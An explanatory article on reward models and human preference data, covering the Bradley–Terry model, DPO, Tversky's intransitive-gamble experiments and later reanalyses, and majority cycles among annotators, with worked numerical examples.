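# Intransitive and incomparable human judgments as evidence against scalar reward models

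## How reward models turn human comparisons into one score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's answer and returns one number representing how good people would find the answer. Developers train reward models on comparisons in which a person, usually called an annotator, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use the model's scores to train a language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants like ChatGPT, to give answers people tend to like.

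If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0, it ranks A above B, B above C, and A above C. Human judgments need not follow such an order. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a group may do so even when none of its members does. Someone may also find neither of two answers better without finding them equally good. AI researchers now cite such judgments as evidence that a single score per answer is the wrong thing to learn. The strength of that evidence depends on what caused the inconsistency, since a careless click and a real conflict of values can look the same in the data.

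### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect human comparisons of its answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers use it for qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness.

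*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, gave an early full account of the procedure. The company hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to each prompt, and had them rank the answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this was a cheap way to get many comparisons. But someone who ranks nine answers in order cannot report a cycle among them, even if they would have reported one when comparing the answers pair by pair. Different annotators could still contradict each other, and those who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

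The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Once the reward model is trained, it scores answers that the language model being trained writes to new prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts that language model towards answers that score well. The objective is the average score minus a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the language model and its starting point. The penalty keeps the language model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. Annotators take no part in this last stage, so any information in their comparisons that the scores don't capture cannot influence it.

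### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from picks to numbers, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and the logistic function σ turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives 50%. The difference in scores equals the log-odds of A beating B, which is the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023). The most common training objective for reward models is still based on it, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

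For each comparison the training loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training adjusts the reward model to bring the average loss down. If the chosen answer already scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one interpretation in which every answer has a single true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the randomness comes from which annotator happens to respond. The formula also fits a single annotator who wavers. A figure of 73% may mean that 73 people in 100 always pick A, or that each of them picks A 73 times in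 100. The reward model trains identically in both cases, although disagreement between people and wavering by one person are different explanations of inconsistent data.

Some developers do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The trick is algebraic. For any reward r, the language model that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form: it gives each answer its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

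r(A) = β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π(A) is the probability of answer A under the trained model and π_ref(A) its probability under the starting model. The extra term is hard to compute, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the old loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score.

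Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model in other variables. DPO still gives each answer a single score, which measures how much more likely that answer has become. Both methods therefore assume that answers can be ranked, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that DPO also inherits the problem of pooling different people's preferences, since it has no theory of whose preferences count.

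### Three answers, worked through

If three answers A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a σ(1), or 73%, probability of beating B, and B the same probability of beating C. A beats C with probability σ(2), or 88%. The first two probabilities determine the third, so nobody has to compare A and C directly. A probability of 73% is odds of 2.72 to 1, and multiplying the odds for the two comparisons gives 7.39 to 1, or 88%. This consequence of the model is called the product rule. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so the rule also means that log-odds add along a chain of comparisons.

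Conversely, the product rule implies the Bradley–Terry model, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955. For a handful of options, we can give any one of them a score of zero and score each of the others by its log-odds of beating that one. The product rule then implies that the log-odds between any two of the others equal the difference between their scores.

An equivalent form of the rule, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes, is that a cycle in one direction must be exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators judge each of the three pairs once, independently. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The chance of the reverse cycle is also 6.4%, so about one such triple in eight comes out cyclic even though the scores put the answers in a consistent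 order. Finding some cycles in comparison data is therefore weak evidence against scores. If cycles in one direction are markedly more common than the reverse, that is much harder to reconcile with scores.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 73% of the time. No scores can fit these results, because the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always sum to zero, while the log-odds they would have to match sum to about 3.

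Training still produces scores, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, again measured by KL divergence. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores depend only on how many comparisons each option wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, every option wins 73 against one rival and 27 against the other, for a total of 100 out of 200. All the options therefore get the same score, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Annotators with a clear preference on each pair thus produce the same scores, and the same training loss of 0.69 per comparison, as annotators who toss coins.

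Training data usually doesn't cover every pair equally, though. Sun and colleagues note that in reward modelling an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once. If nobody compares C with A, the scores 2, 1 and 0 fit the remaining two pairs perfectly, and the reward model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, when the true figure in this example is 27%. A cycle may therefore cause wrong predictions without being visible in ordinary training data.

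### Completeness, transitivity and gaps that add up

The Bradley–Terry model makes three assumptions, each stronger than the last. The first, completeness, means that for any two options, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. When choices vary, "preferred" means picked more than half the time. The second, transitivity, adds that preferences carry over along a chain, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If C is instead preferred to A, the three preferences form a cycle. The third, the product rule, fixes the size of each preference as well as its direction.

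In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used completeness, transitivity and other axioms to show that a rational person's preferences can be represented by a single utility function. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert writes that RLHF relies on this result to justify a scalar reward. He doubts that the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can become intransitive when the choice is complex.

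A failure of the product rule is a much less serious problem for a scalar score than a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the product rule fails because it predicts 88% for the last pair, but the ranking A, B, C still holds. Sometimes the rule fails only because of the choice of curve. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function, and from two steps of 73% it predicts 89% where Bradley–Terry predicts 88%, a difference too small to detect in most datasets. Evidence that Bradley–Terry gets the probabilities wrong is therefore not by itself evidence that people's judgments lack an order, and only the lack of an order would rule out a score altogether.

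The fitted scores may not recover the order. The table shows the closest Bradley–Terry fit to each of four datasets, assuming every pair is compared equally often.

| A beats B / B beats C / A beats C, in the data | Order in the data | Same three figures, as fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 73% / 73% / 88% | A, B, C | 73% / 73% / 88% |
| 73% / 73% / 73% | A, B, C | 66% / 66% / 80% |
| 51% / 99% / 51% | A, B, C | 33% / 81% / 69% |
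| 73% / 73% / 27% | none (a cycle) | 50% / 50% / 50% |

If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry fit gets every probability wrong but ranks the three correctly. If those rates are instead 51%, 99% and 51%, A still narrowly beats both rivals, but the fit ranks B first because B wins so often against C. Some set of scores would rank A first, B second and C third, but minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss does not produce it.

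How much the gaps between scores matter depends on how developers use the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since stretching the scores without reordering them doesn't change which answer is best. That is right if the developer samples several answers and keeps the top one, but less clear under the objective with the penalty. There the ideal language model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so doubling the gap between two answers squares the factor by which their relative odds change. The language model would still move towards the better answer, but by the wrong amount.

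Among n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model has only n−1 free parameters, one score per option with one of them fixed at zero. With three options, the model has 2 parameters for 3 pairs, and the missing number is the sum of the log-odds around the loop, which the model sets to zero. With nine options it has 8 parameters for 36 pairs, and with a hundred, 99 for 4,950. This restriction lets the model predict pairs that nobody has compared. Much of what it rules out has nothing to do with cycles, because it also excludes preferences that rank the options consistently but whose log-odds don't add up exactly.

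### Ties, cycles and incomparability

Completeness can also fail, and this failure is different from a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines preference and indifference from a single relation, "at least as good as", which also allows for incomparability. If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, A is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are tied. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable rather than tied.

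The standard illustration is the philosopher Joseph Raz's choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't clearly do so. This is the small-improvement test, which distinguishes incomparability from a tie. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh discuss the case and rival explanations of it in *Incommensurable Values* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2025). One career may be better although nobody can tell which, or "better" may be vague and have borderline cases, as "bald" does.

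Some philosophers use "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably, and others distinguish them in conflicting ways. It helps to reserve "incommensurable" for goods that lack a common measure. If frankness and kindness are incommensurable, a frank answer and a kind one may be incomparable for that reason.

A cycle violates transitivity but not completeness, because every pair in it has a winner. Incomparable options violate completeness, because people neither prefer one nor judge them equal, though the preferences that do exist may still be transitive. A tie violates neither assumption, and equal scores represent it exactly. Scores can't represent incomparability, because two scores are either equal, which means a tie, or unequal, which means a preference.

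Many theorists find completeness the least secure of the standard assumptions, even for ideally rational people. Lederman (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. Annotation tools tend to hide failures of completeness. The scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer. Some other interfaces allow ties, but a tie doesn't show whether the annotator found the answers equal or incomparable.

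### Four explanations of inconsistent data

A set of comparisons may fit no single order for at least four reasons. First, the comparisons may contain noise, because an annotator's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to what they value, such as haste or a misread sentence. Second, annotators may disagree with each other. Each has a consistent order, but the orders differ, and pooling them can produce a majority cycle, which no score can represent. Third, one person may have cyclic preferences, steadily preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different feature of the answers decides each comparison. Fourth, the answers may be incomparable. They are good in ways that have no common measure, and neither is better, but the annotator has to pick one anyway.

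The Bradley–Terry model allows for noise, and more data helps average it out as long as the noise affects all pairs about equally and the preferred answer still wins more than half the time. If annotators rush so much that they pick at random, no amount of data can recover their preferences, and noise that affects some pairs more than others can put the fitted scores in the wrong order. The other explanations call for different remedies, and researchers may not be able to tell from comparisons alone which one applies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and differences between annotators as separate violations of the model. It cites a proof that when annotators differ, pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them. To identify that mix, researchers need each annotator to rank at least three answers.

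## Tversky's gambles and the search for people with intransitive preferences

A cycle in pooled comparisons may only mean that people disagree with each other. To find out whether one person's preferences can run in a cycle, researchers have to ask that person to compare the same options many times. The best-known attempt is the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky set out to show that some people reliably produce cycles when the experimenter chooses the options carefully. Researchers still cite the paper as proof of the broader claim that people are intransitive.

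### Five gambles and eight students

Each of Tversky's five gambles offered some chance of a cash prize and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to overlook it when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. When the same people compared a and e, he expected them to notice the larger difference in chance and choose e.

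Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a screening session. Eight of them showed the expected pattern, taking the bigger prize on at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferring e to a, and only these eight went on to the main experiment. Once a week for five weeks, they compared each of the ten pairs four times, for a total of 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. They could not declare a tie, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

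Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices, and the cycle was statistically significant for five in Tversky's test. One student chose gamble a over c in 14 of 20 choices, c over e in 12, and e over a in 17. All the violations ran in the predicted direction, which random errors would not produce. In an interview afterwards, one student said they ignored small differences in probability but not large ones. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

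A second experiment used college applicants instead of gambles. Each applicant had a percentile rank for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, and the instructions said that ability mattered most. Of 36 students, 15 passed the screening, and Tversky then built new sets of applicants for each of them, based on how large a difference the student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples were cyclic, though none of the students had noticed. Tversky expected 20% from people who have a consistent order but sometimes make mistakes.

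### A rule that ignores small differences

The rule behind both experiments has the technical name lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it looks first at the more important attribute and decides by that if the difference exceeds some threshold. If it doesn't, they decide by the other attribute. Suppose a student treats the chance of winning as more important but ignores differences of 2/24 or less:

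- Between a and c, the chances differ by 2/24, so the student compares prizes and picks a, for $5.00 rather than $4.50.
- Between c and e, the chances again differ by 2/24, and the student picks c, for $4.50 rather than $4.00.
- Between a and e, the chances differ by 4/24, so the student picks e.

The result is a cycle, the same one that appears in the choices of the student who picked a over c 14 times.

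People can have intransitive preferences even when they use all the information they have. Tversky distinguished two ways of comparing options with several attributes. People can add up each option's merits and then compare the totals, which never produces a cycle. A reward model likewise scores each answer on its own. People can also compare two options one attribute at a time, judge how much better or worse one is on each, and add up the differences. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this second method is guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size.

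To see how it can fail, suppose an annotator rates three answers on three qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that this annotator gives large differences extra weight, counting a difference of 2 as 4 and a difference of 1 as 1. A beats B by 2 points on accuracy and loses by 1 on each of the other qualities, so A wins by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. By the same arithmetic, B beats C because of its clarity, and C beats A because of its warmth. The annotator has used every rating and still ends up in a cycle. Adding up each answer's ratings would have produced a three-way tie at 6.

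### An order that shifts from moment to moment

Tversky tested for weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A,C) is also at least 1/2, where P(A,B) is the chance that a person picks A over B.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that a person can violate this condition without ever having an intransitive preference. Their example is a professor who repeatedly picks between two meeting places proposed by a student. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and picks whichever place is nearer. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, and the cycle comes from pooling the days,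 much as a majority cycle comes from pooling different people's preferences.

They therefore propose a different test. Any order of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If a person always has some order, however often it changes, the chances of these three choices can add up to at most 2. Since P(C,A) equals 1 − P(A,C), this is the same as

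P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1,

which is known as the triangle inequality.

Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity fails, because P(A,C) is only 0.4. But the triangle inequality holds, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8, which is below the limit of 1, so a changing preference order could explain the choices. For instance, the person might switch evenly between the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B 60% of the time, and have any of the six possible orders at random for the rest. Each of the three choices then has a probability of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 60%. Regenwetter and colleagues call this a mixture model. It can explain an even cycle of up to two-thirds per pair. It can't explain a cycle of 73% per pair, like the one in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, because 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.27 is 1.19.

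The professor's choices are rational under the mixture model, but a single score still fits them no better than it would fit a true cycle. Scores that depended on the day of the week would predict her choices perfectly, so a developer facing this kind of inconsistency could look for the missing context and give it to the reward model. But added context won't help if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A all at the same moment.

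### How much of Tversky's evidence survives

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found that Tversky had used a standard significance test that does not apply to conditions stated as inequalities. With the correct test, only one student's violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of the original paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

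They then tested the triangle inequality on data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies. Six of Tversky's eight students violated it, but chance could explain all but one of these violations. Four of the 107 data sets that pooled different people's choices showed significant violations, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce. Pooled data are weak evidence about individuals, though, because combining people who rank the options differently can easily hide a few whose preferences are cyclic.

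Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student made 20 choices per pair on three sets of gambles: the original ones at 2007 prices, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student broke the triangle inequality significantly on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did on the third set.

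The same data show that counting cycles is a misleading way to identify intransitive preferences. In one of the two sets of choices that failed the test, 29 of 200 triples were cyclic. Twelve sets that passed had more cycles than that, and six of those twelve satisfied the inequality perfectly. A person who is close to indifferent will produce many cycles by chance.

### Separating errors from preferences

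The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objects in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) that the triangle inequality can't settle the question either. He gives the example of someone who always prefers A to B to C but chooses wrongly 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on A against C. This gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which breaks the inequality although the person's order never changes. Intransitive preferences can also satisfy both conditions, as when a person has a cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the order A-B-C the rest of the time.

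Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. Participants answer each question twice within a short session, and the model treats any change of answer as an error. If the error rate on a question is e, people will contradict themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), so 18% reversals imply an error rate of 10%. Each question gets its own error rate. The model uses the full pattern of repeated answers to estimate how often people truly hold each of the six possible orders and each of the two possible cycles. This depends on preferences not changing during a session, although he reports simulations in which the test of transitivity still worked when they did.

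He applied the model to data from *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018), which used 11 triples of gambles designed to detect people who choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. In one triple, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds: 15, 15 and 3 for X, 10, 10 and 10 for Y, and 27, 5 and 5 for Z. If the gambles are played independently, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always chooses the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

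One hundred people compared every pair twice. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 triples, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. He estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of participants had these reverse cycles, and the average over all 11 triples was 18%. In the triple just described, 26 people gave the reverse cycle both times and nobody gave the predicted one both times. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this difference, but the 51% estimate for this triple is uncertain because the model fit the triple badly.

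A group result like this could mean that everyone cycles occasionally or that a few people do so steadily. To find out which, Birnbaum took four of the triples and had students make each choice 60 times, over 30 short sessions totalling up to two hours. Of the 22 students whose answers were consistent enough to analyse, seven had significant cycles at least some of the time. Only one kept to a cycle almost throughout. Another cycled steadily on two triples and had a consistent order on the other two. A third gave mostly transitive answers for 21 sessions, then switched to the same cycle on all four triples for the rest. Birnbaum estimated that between 8% and 33% of the remaining four students' preference patterns were cyclic.

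Three of the seven satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed them. However, the reverse cycle, estimated at 51% in the earlier group, accounted for only 2% of patterns on the same triple in the new one. Some people do have lasting cycles, but it is hard to predict from the gambles alone who has them and in which direction.

### Fast choices as evidence

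*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) adds a different kind of evidence, the time each choice takes. People usually decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when one option is clearly better for them. Slow choices are therefore more likely to be mistakes. If noise caused most cycles, at least one choice in each cycle should tend to be slow.

They turn this into a formal test. A person's data reveal a preference for A over B if, for every time limit t,

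P(A,B) × F(A,t) ≥ P(B,A) × F(B,t),

where F(A,t) is the share of the person's A choices that took no longer than t, and F(B,t) is the same for B choices. In other words, whatever deadline we set, the person picked A at least as often as B among the choices that met it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that any model that fits such data must then have the person preferring A or being indifferent, as long as noise averages out to zero and stronger preferences lead to faster choices. They need no further assumption about the shape of the noise. If the data reveal preferences all the way round a cycle, and at least one of them is strict, no model with transitive preferences can explain it.

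The method also handles preference orders that shift. Suppose a person switches evenly between A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and values the best option at 2, the middle one at 1 and the worst at 0. A beats B by 1 under two of these orders, and B beats A by 2 under the other. The person picks A more often, but should pick B faster because the preference behind those choices is stronger. At a short enough deadline, B would be chosen more often than A, so the test would not show a preference for A.

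In an earlier experiment, one participant had a cycle with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, and another had a cycle with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%. Both violate weak stochastic transitivity, but only the second counts as a cycle under the response-time test. The second participant repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance for a larger prize. This is the reverse of the pattern Tversky predicted.

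The data come from two experiments on simple lotteries. In one, 60 people chose a lottery from each of 20 pairs, 12 times under each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people chose from each of ten pairs 20 times in a brain scanner. On average, participants' majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of possible cycles in the larger experiment and 15% in the smaller. Every choice was fast by that participant's own standards in 54% of the violations in the larger experiment and 90% in the smaller. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude from the formal test that a substantial part of the violations reflects truly cyclic preferences.

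This is the strongest case against noise as a general explanation, but it depends on how well speed indicates strength of preference. Someone who has made the same choice 20 times may answer quickly out of habit. They may also answer quickly because they are applying a simple rule, and might still reject the cycle in their choices if they saw it.

### How common cycles are, and what gambles can tell us about AI answers

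In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared models of individual choice on Tversky's data and on four repeats of his experiment, from 1977, 2010, 2011 (by Regenwetter and colleagues) and 2014. For each condition, the table gives the number of people whose choices provided strong statistical support for a model that breaks it.

| Experiment | People tested | Break weak stochastic transitivity | Break the triangle inequality |
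|---|---|---|---|
| 1969, after screening | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 1977, after screening | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2010 | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| 2011 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| 2014 | 29 | 11 | 8 |

In the three experiments without screening, 31 of 77 people (40%) broke weak stochastic transitivity and 20 (26%) broke the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues got a much lower figure largely because they counted a person as intransitive only if a shifting order could be ruled out, while Ranyard and colleagues asked which model had the most support. With 20 choices per pair, models with and without cycles often both fit. For four of the six 1969 students with cycles, both pass an ordinary significance test.

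Noise is still a poor explanation for the people in the table, because their cycles are predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used one set of each person's choices to predict whether another set would break weak stochastic transitivity. The second set broke it for 20 of the 29 people they predicted it would, and for only 5 of 31 others. The threshold rule has less support. Of the 41 people in the table whose choices broke weak stochastic transitivity, 31 were better described by a model in which people weigh all the differences against each other, and only four by a model with a threshold.

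The 40% figure applies to gambles that Tversky designed to produce cycles, and small changes to those gambles made cycles less common. When he tried three versions on 36 new students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern on the original gambles, six when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight when he cut the steps in the prize. He also listed seven earlier experiments, none of which had found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Those seven are probably a better guide to choices between options that weren't designed to produce cycles.

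AI answers differ from these gambles in ways that should mostly make cycles rarer. Each gamble has two attributes, shown separately, and a gamble that is better on one is worse on the other. AI answers have many unlabeled qualities, and a better answer is often better in several ways at once. Tversky expected people to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one after the other, and to compare attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one at a time. Annotators who read two answers in full are closer to the first situation. Cycles may be more likely when annotators fill in a form that asks which answer is more accurate, then which is clearer, then which is friendlier, because this is closer to the second situation.

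Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and accepts power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras, each of which seems cheap next to the price of the car. But the buyer would rather have the basic model than the resulting $2,593 car. An annotator might likewise approve each caveat or example added to an answer and still prefer the short original to the final version. Tversky thought that rules of thumb serve people well as long as "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". Training a language model to win comparisons is a search for whatever annotators favour, so it might find weaknesses in their rules of thumb even if ordinary answers rarely expose them.

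Even when an annotator has a stable cycle, it isn't obvious that a reward model should reproduce it. Most of the students Tversky interviewed said that people's preferences should be transitive, and he cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon in which people who saw their own intransitive choices tended to change them to fit a consistent order. For annotators like these, a single score may be closer to what they would choose on reflection than their original comparisons are.

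## Majority cycles among annotators who are each consistent

The French mathematician Condorcet described majority cycles in 1785, in his work on voting. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer answer A to answer B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. None of the annotators has made a mistake, and asking the same people again would produce the same cycle.

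The triangle inequality, which Regenwetter and colleagues used for individuals, also applies to groups. If each annotator is consistent and the same population judges all three pairs, the three majorities in a cycle can't average more than two-thirds, however many annotators take part. Disagreement between consistent people therefore can't fully explain a cycle in which each majority is 73%. Random mistakes wouldn't explain the excess either, because they pull majorities towards 50%. A cycle that averages two-thirds or less could come from disagreement, from people with cyclic preferences, or from both.

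### Cycles between averages

Win rates between language models can form a cycle even when every comparison between two answers follows one scale. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example based on nontransitive dice, which Martin Gardner wrote about in 1970. Suppose a prompt has nine possible answers with qualities from 1 to 9, and everyone agrees on these qualities. Three language models each pick at random from three of the answers.

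| Language model | Quality of its answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

X beats Y in five of the nine equally likely pairings, because X's 9 beats all of Y's answers and its 2 and 4 each beat Y's 1. Y beats Z at the same rate, and so does Z against X. Yet a reward model can score all nine answers perfectly, and its scores give the three language models the same average. The cycle appears because win rates count a 1-point win as much as an 8-point win. A cycle in win rates between language models therefore doesn't prove that people's judgments of individual answers lack an order.

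Suppose the same numbers instead represent how much different annotators like three answers, X, Y and Z, and each annotator's opinion of one answer is independent of their opinion of the others. Each annotator then ranks the answers consistently, but the majority preference still forms a cycle. The answers are equally popular on average and differ only in how opinions are spread. For example, a third of annotators love X, while the rest find it below average.

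### When scores can match the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no vote is exactly tied, scores that match the majority preference in every pair exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. Scores match the majority preference in a pair when the answer that most annotators prefer has the higher score.

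If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. This establishes one half of the proof.

For the other half, we can always line up the answers so that each one beats the next, by adding them one at a time and placing each just before the first answer it beats, or at the end if it beats none. If an answer further back beat one nearer the front, those two and the answers between them would form a cycle. So if there are no cycles, every answer beats all the answers behind it, and any scores that decrease along the line match the majority.

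Liu and colleagues also show that we only need to check groups of three, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If D beats B, B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, A, B and D form a cycle.

The theorem covers every way of scoring answers, including those that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. But it only concerns whether suitable scores exist, and training may not find them. In the earlier example with majorities of 51%, 99% and 51%, the answers had a clear order, but the Bradley–Terry fit put the wrong one first.

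### How likely a cycle is

If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, there are 216 equally likely combinations. Twelve of them, or 5.6%, produce a majority cycle. This share rises to about 8.8% as the number of annotators grows.

A cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. Liu and colleagues divide the answers into separate groups of three, each of which has a 17/18 chance of avoiding a cycle. Nine answers make three groups, so the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)³, or 16%. For 30 answers it is at least 44%, and for 100 at least 85%. The true chances are higher, because these figures exclude cycles that span different groups.

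Random rankings are a poor description of real annotators, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to what they call the Luce model. It gives every answer a positive weight λ. An annotator's ranking comes from a series of draws: the top answer is drawn with probability proportional to its weight, then the second from those that remain, and so on. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is

λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B) + λ(C)) × λ(B) / (λ(B) + λ(C)).

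If there are at least three annotators and all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The paper that proves this concludes that methods based on reward models cannot fully align a language model with human preferences.

Under the Luce model, the population as a whole has no cycles, so that conclusion is too strong. The chance that an annotator ranks A above B is λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. Liu and colleagues warn against confusing their model with the Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, but the formula is the same as the one for Plackett–Luce in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. A reward model that learned log λ would therefore match the population's pairwise preferences exactly.

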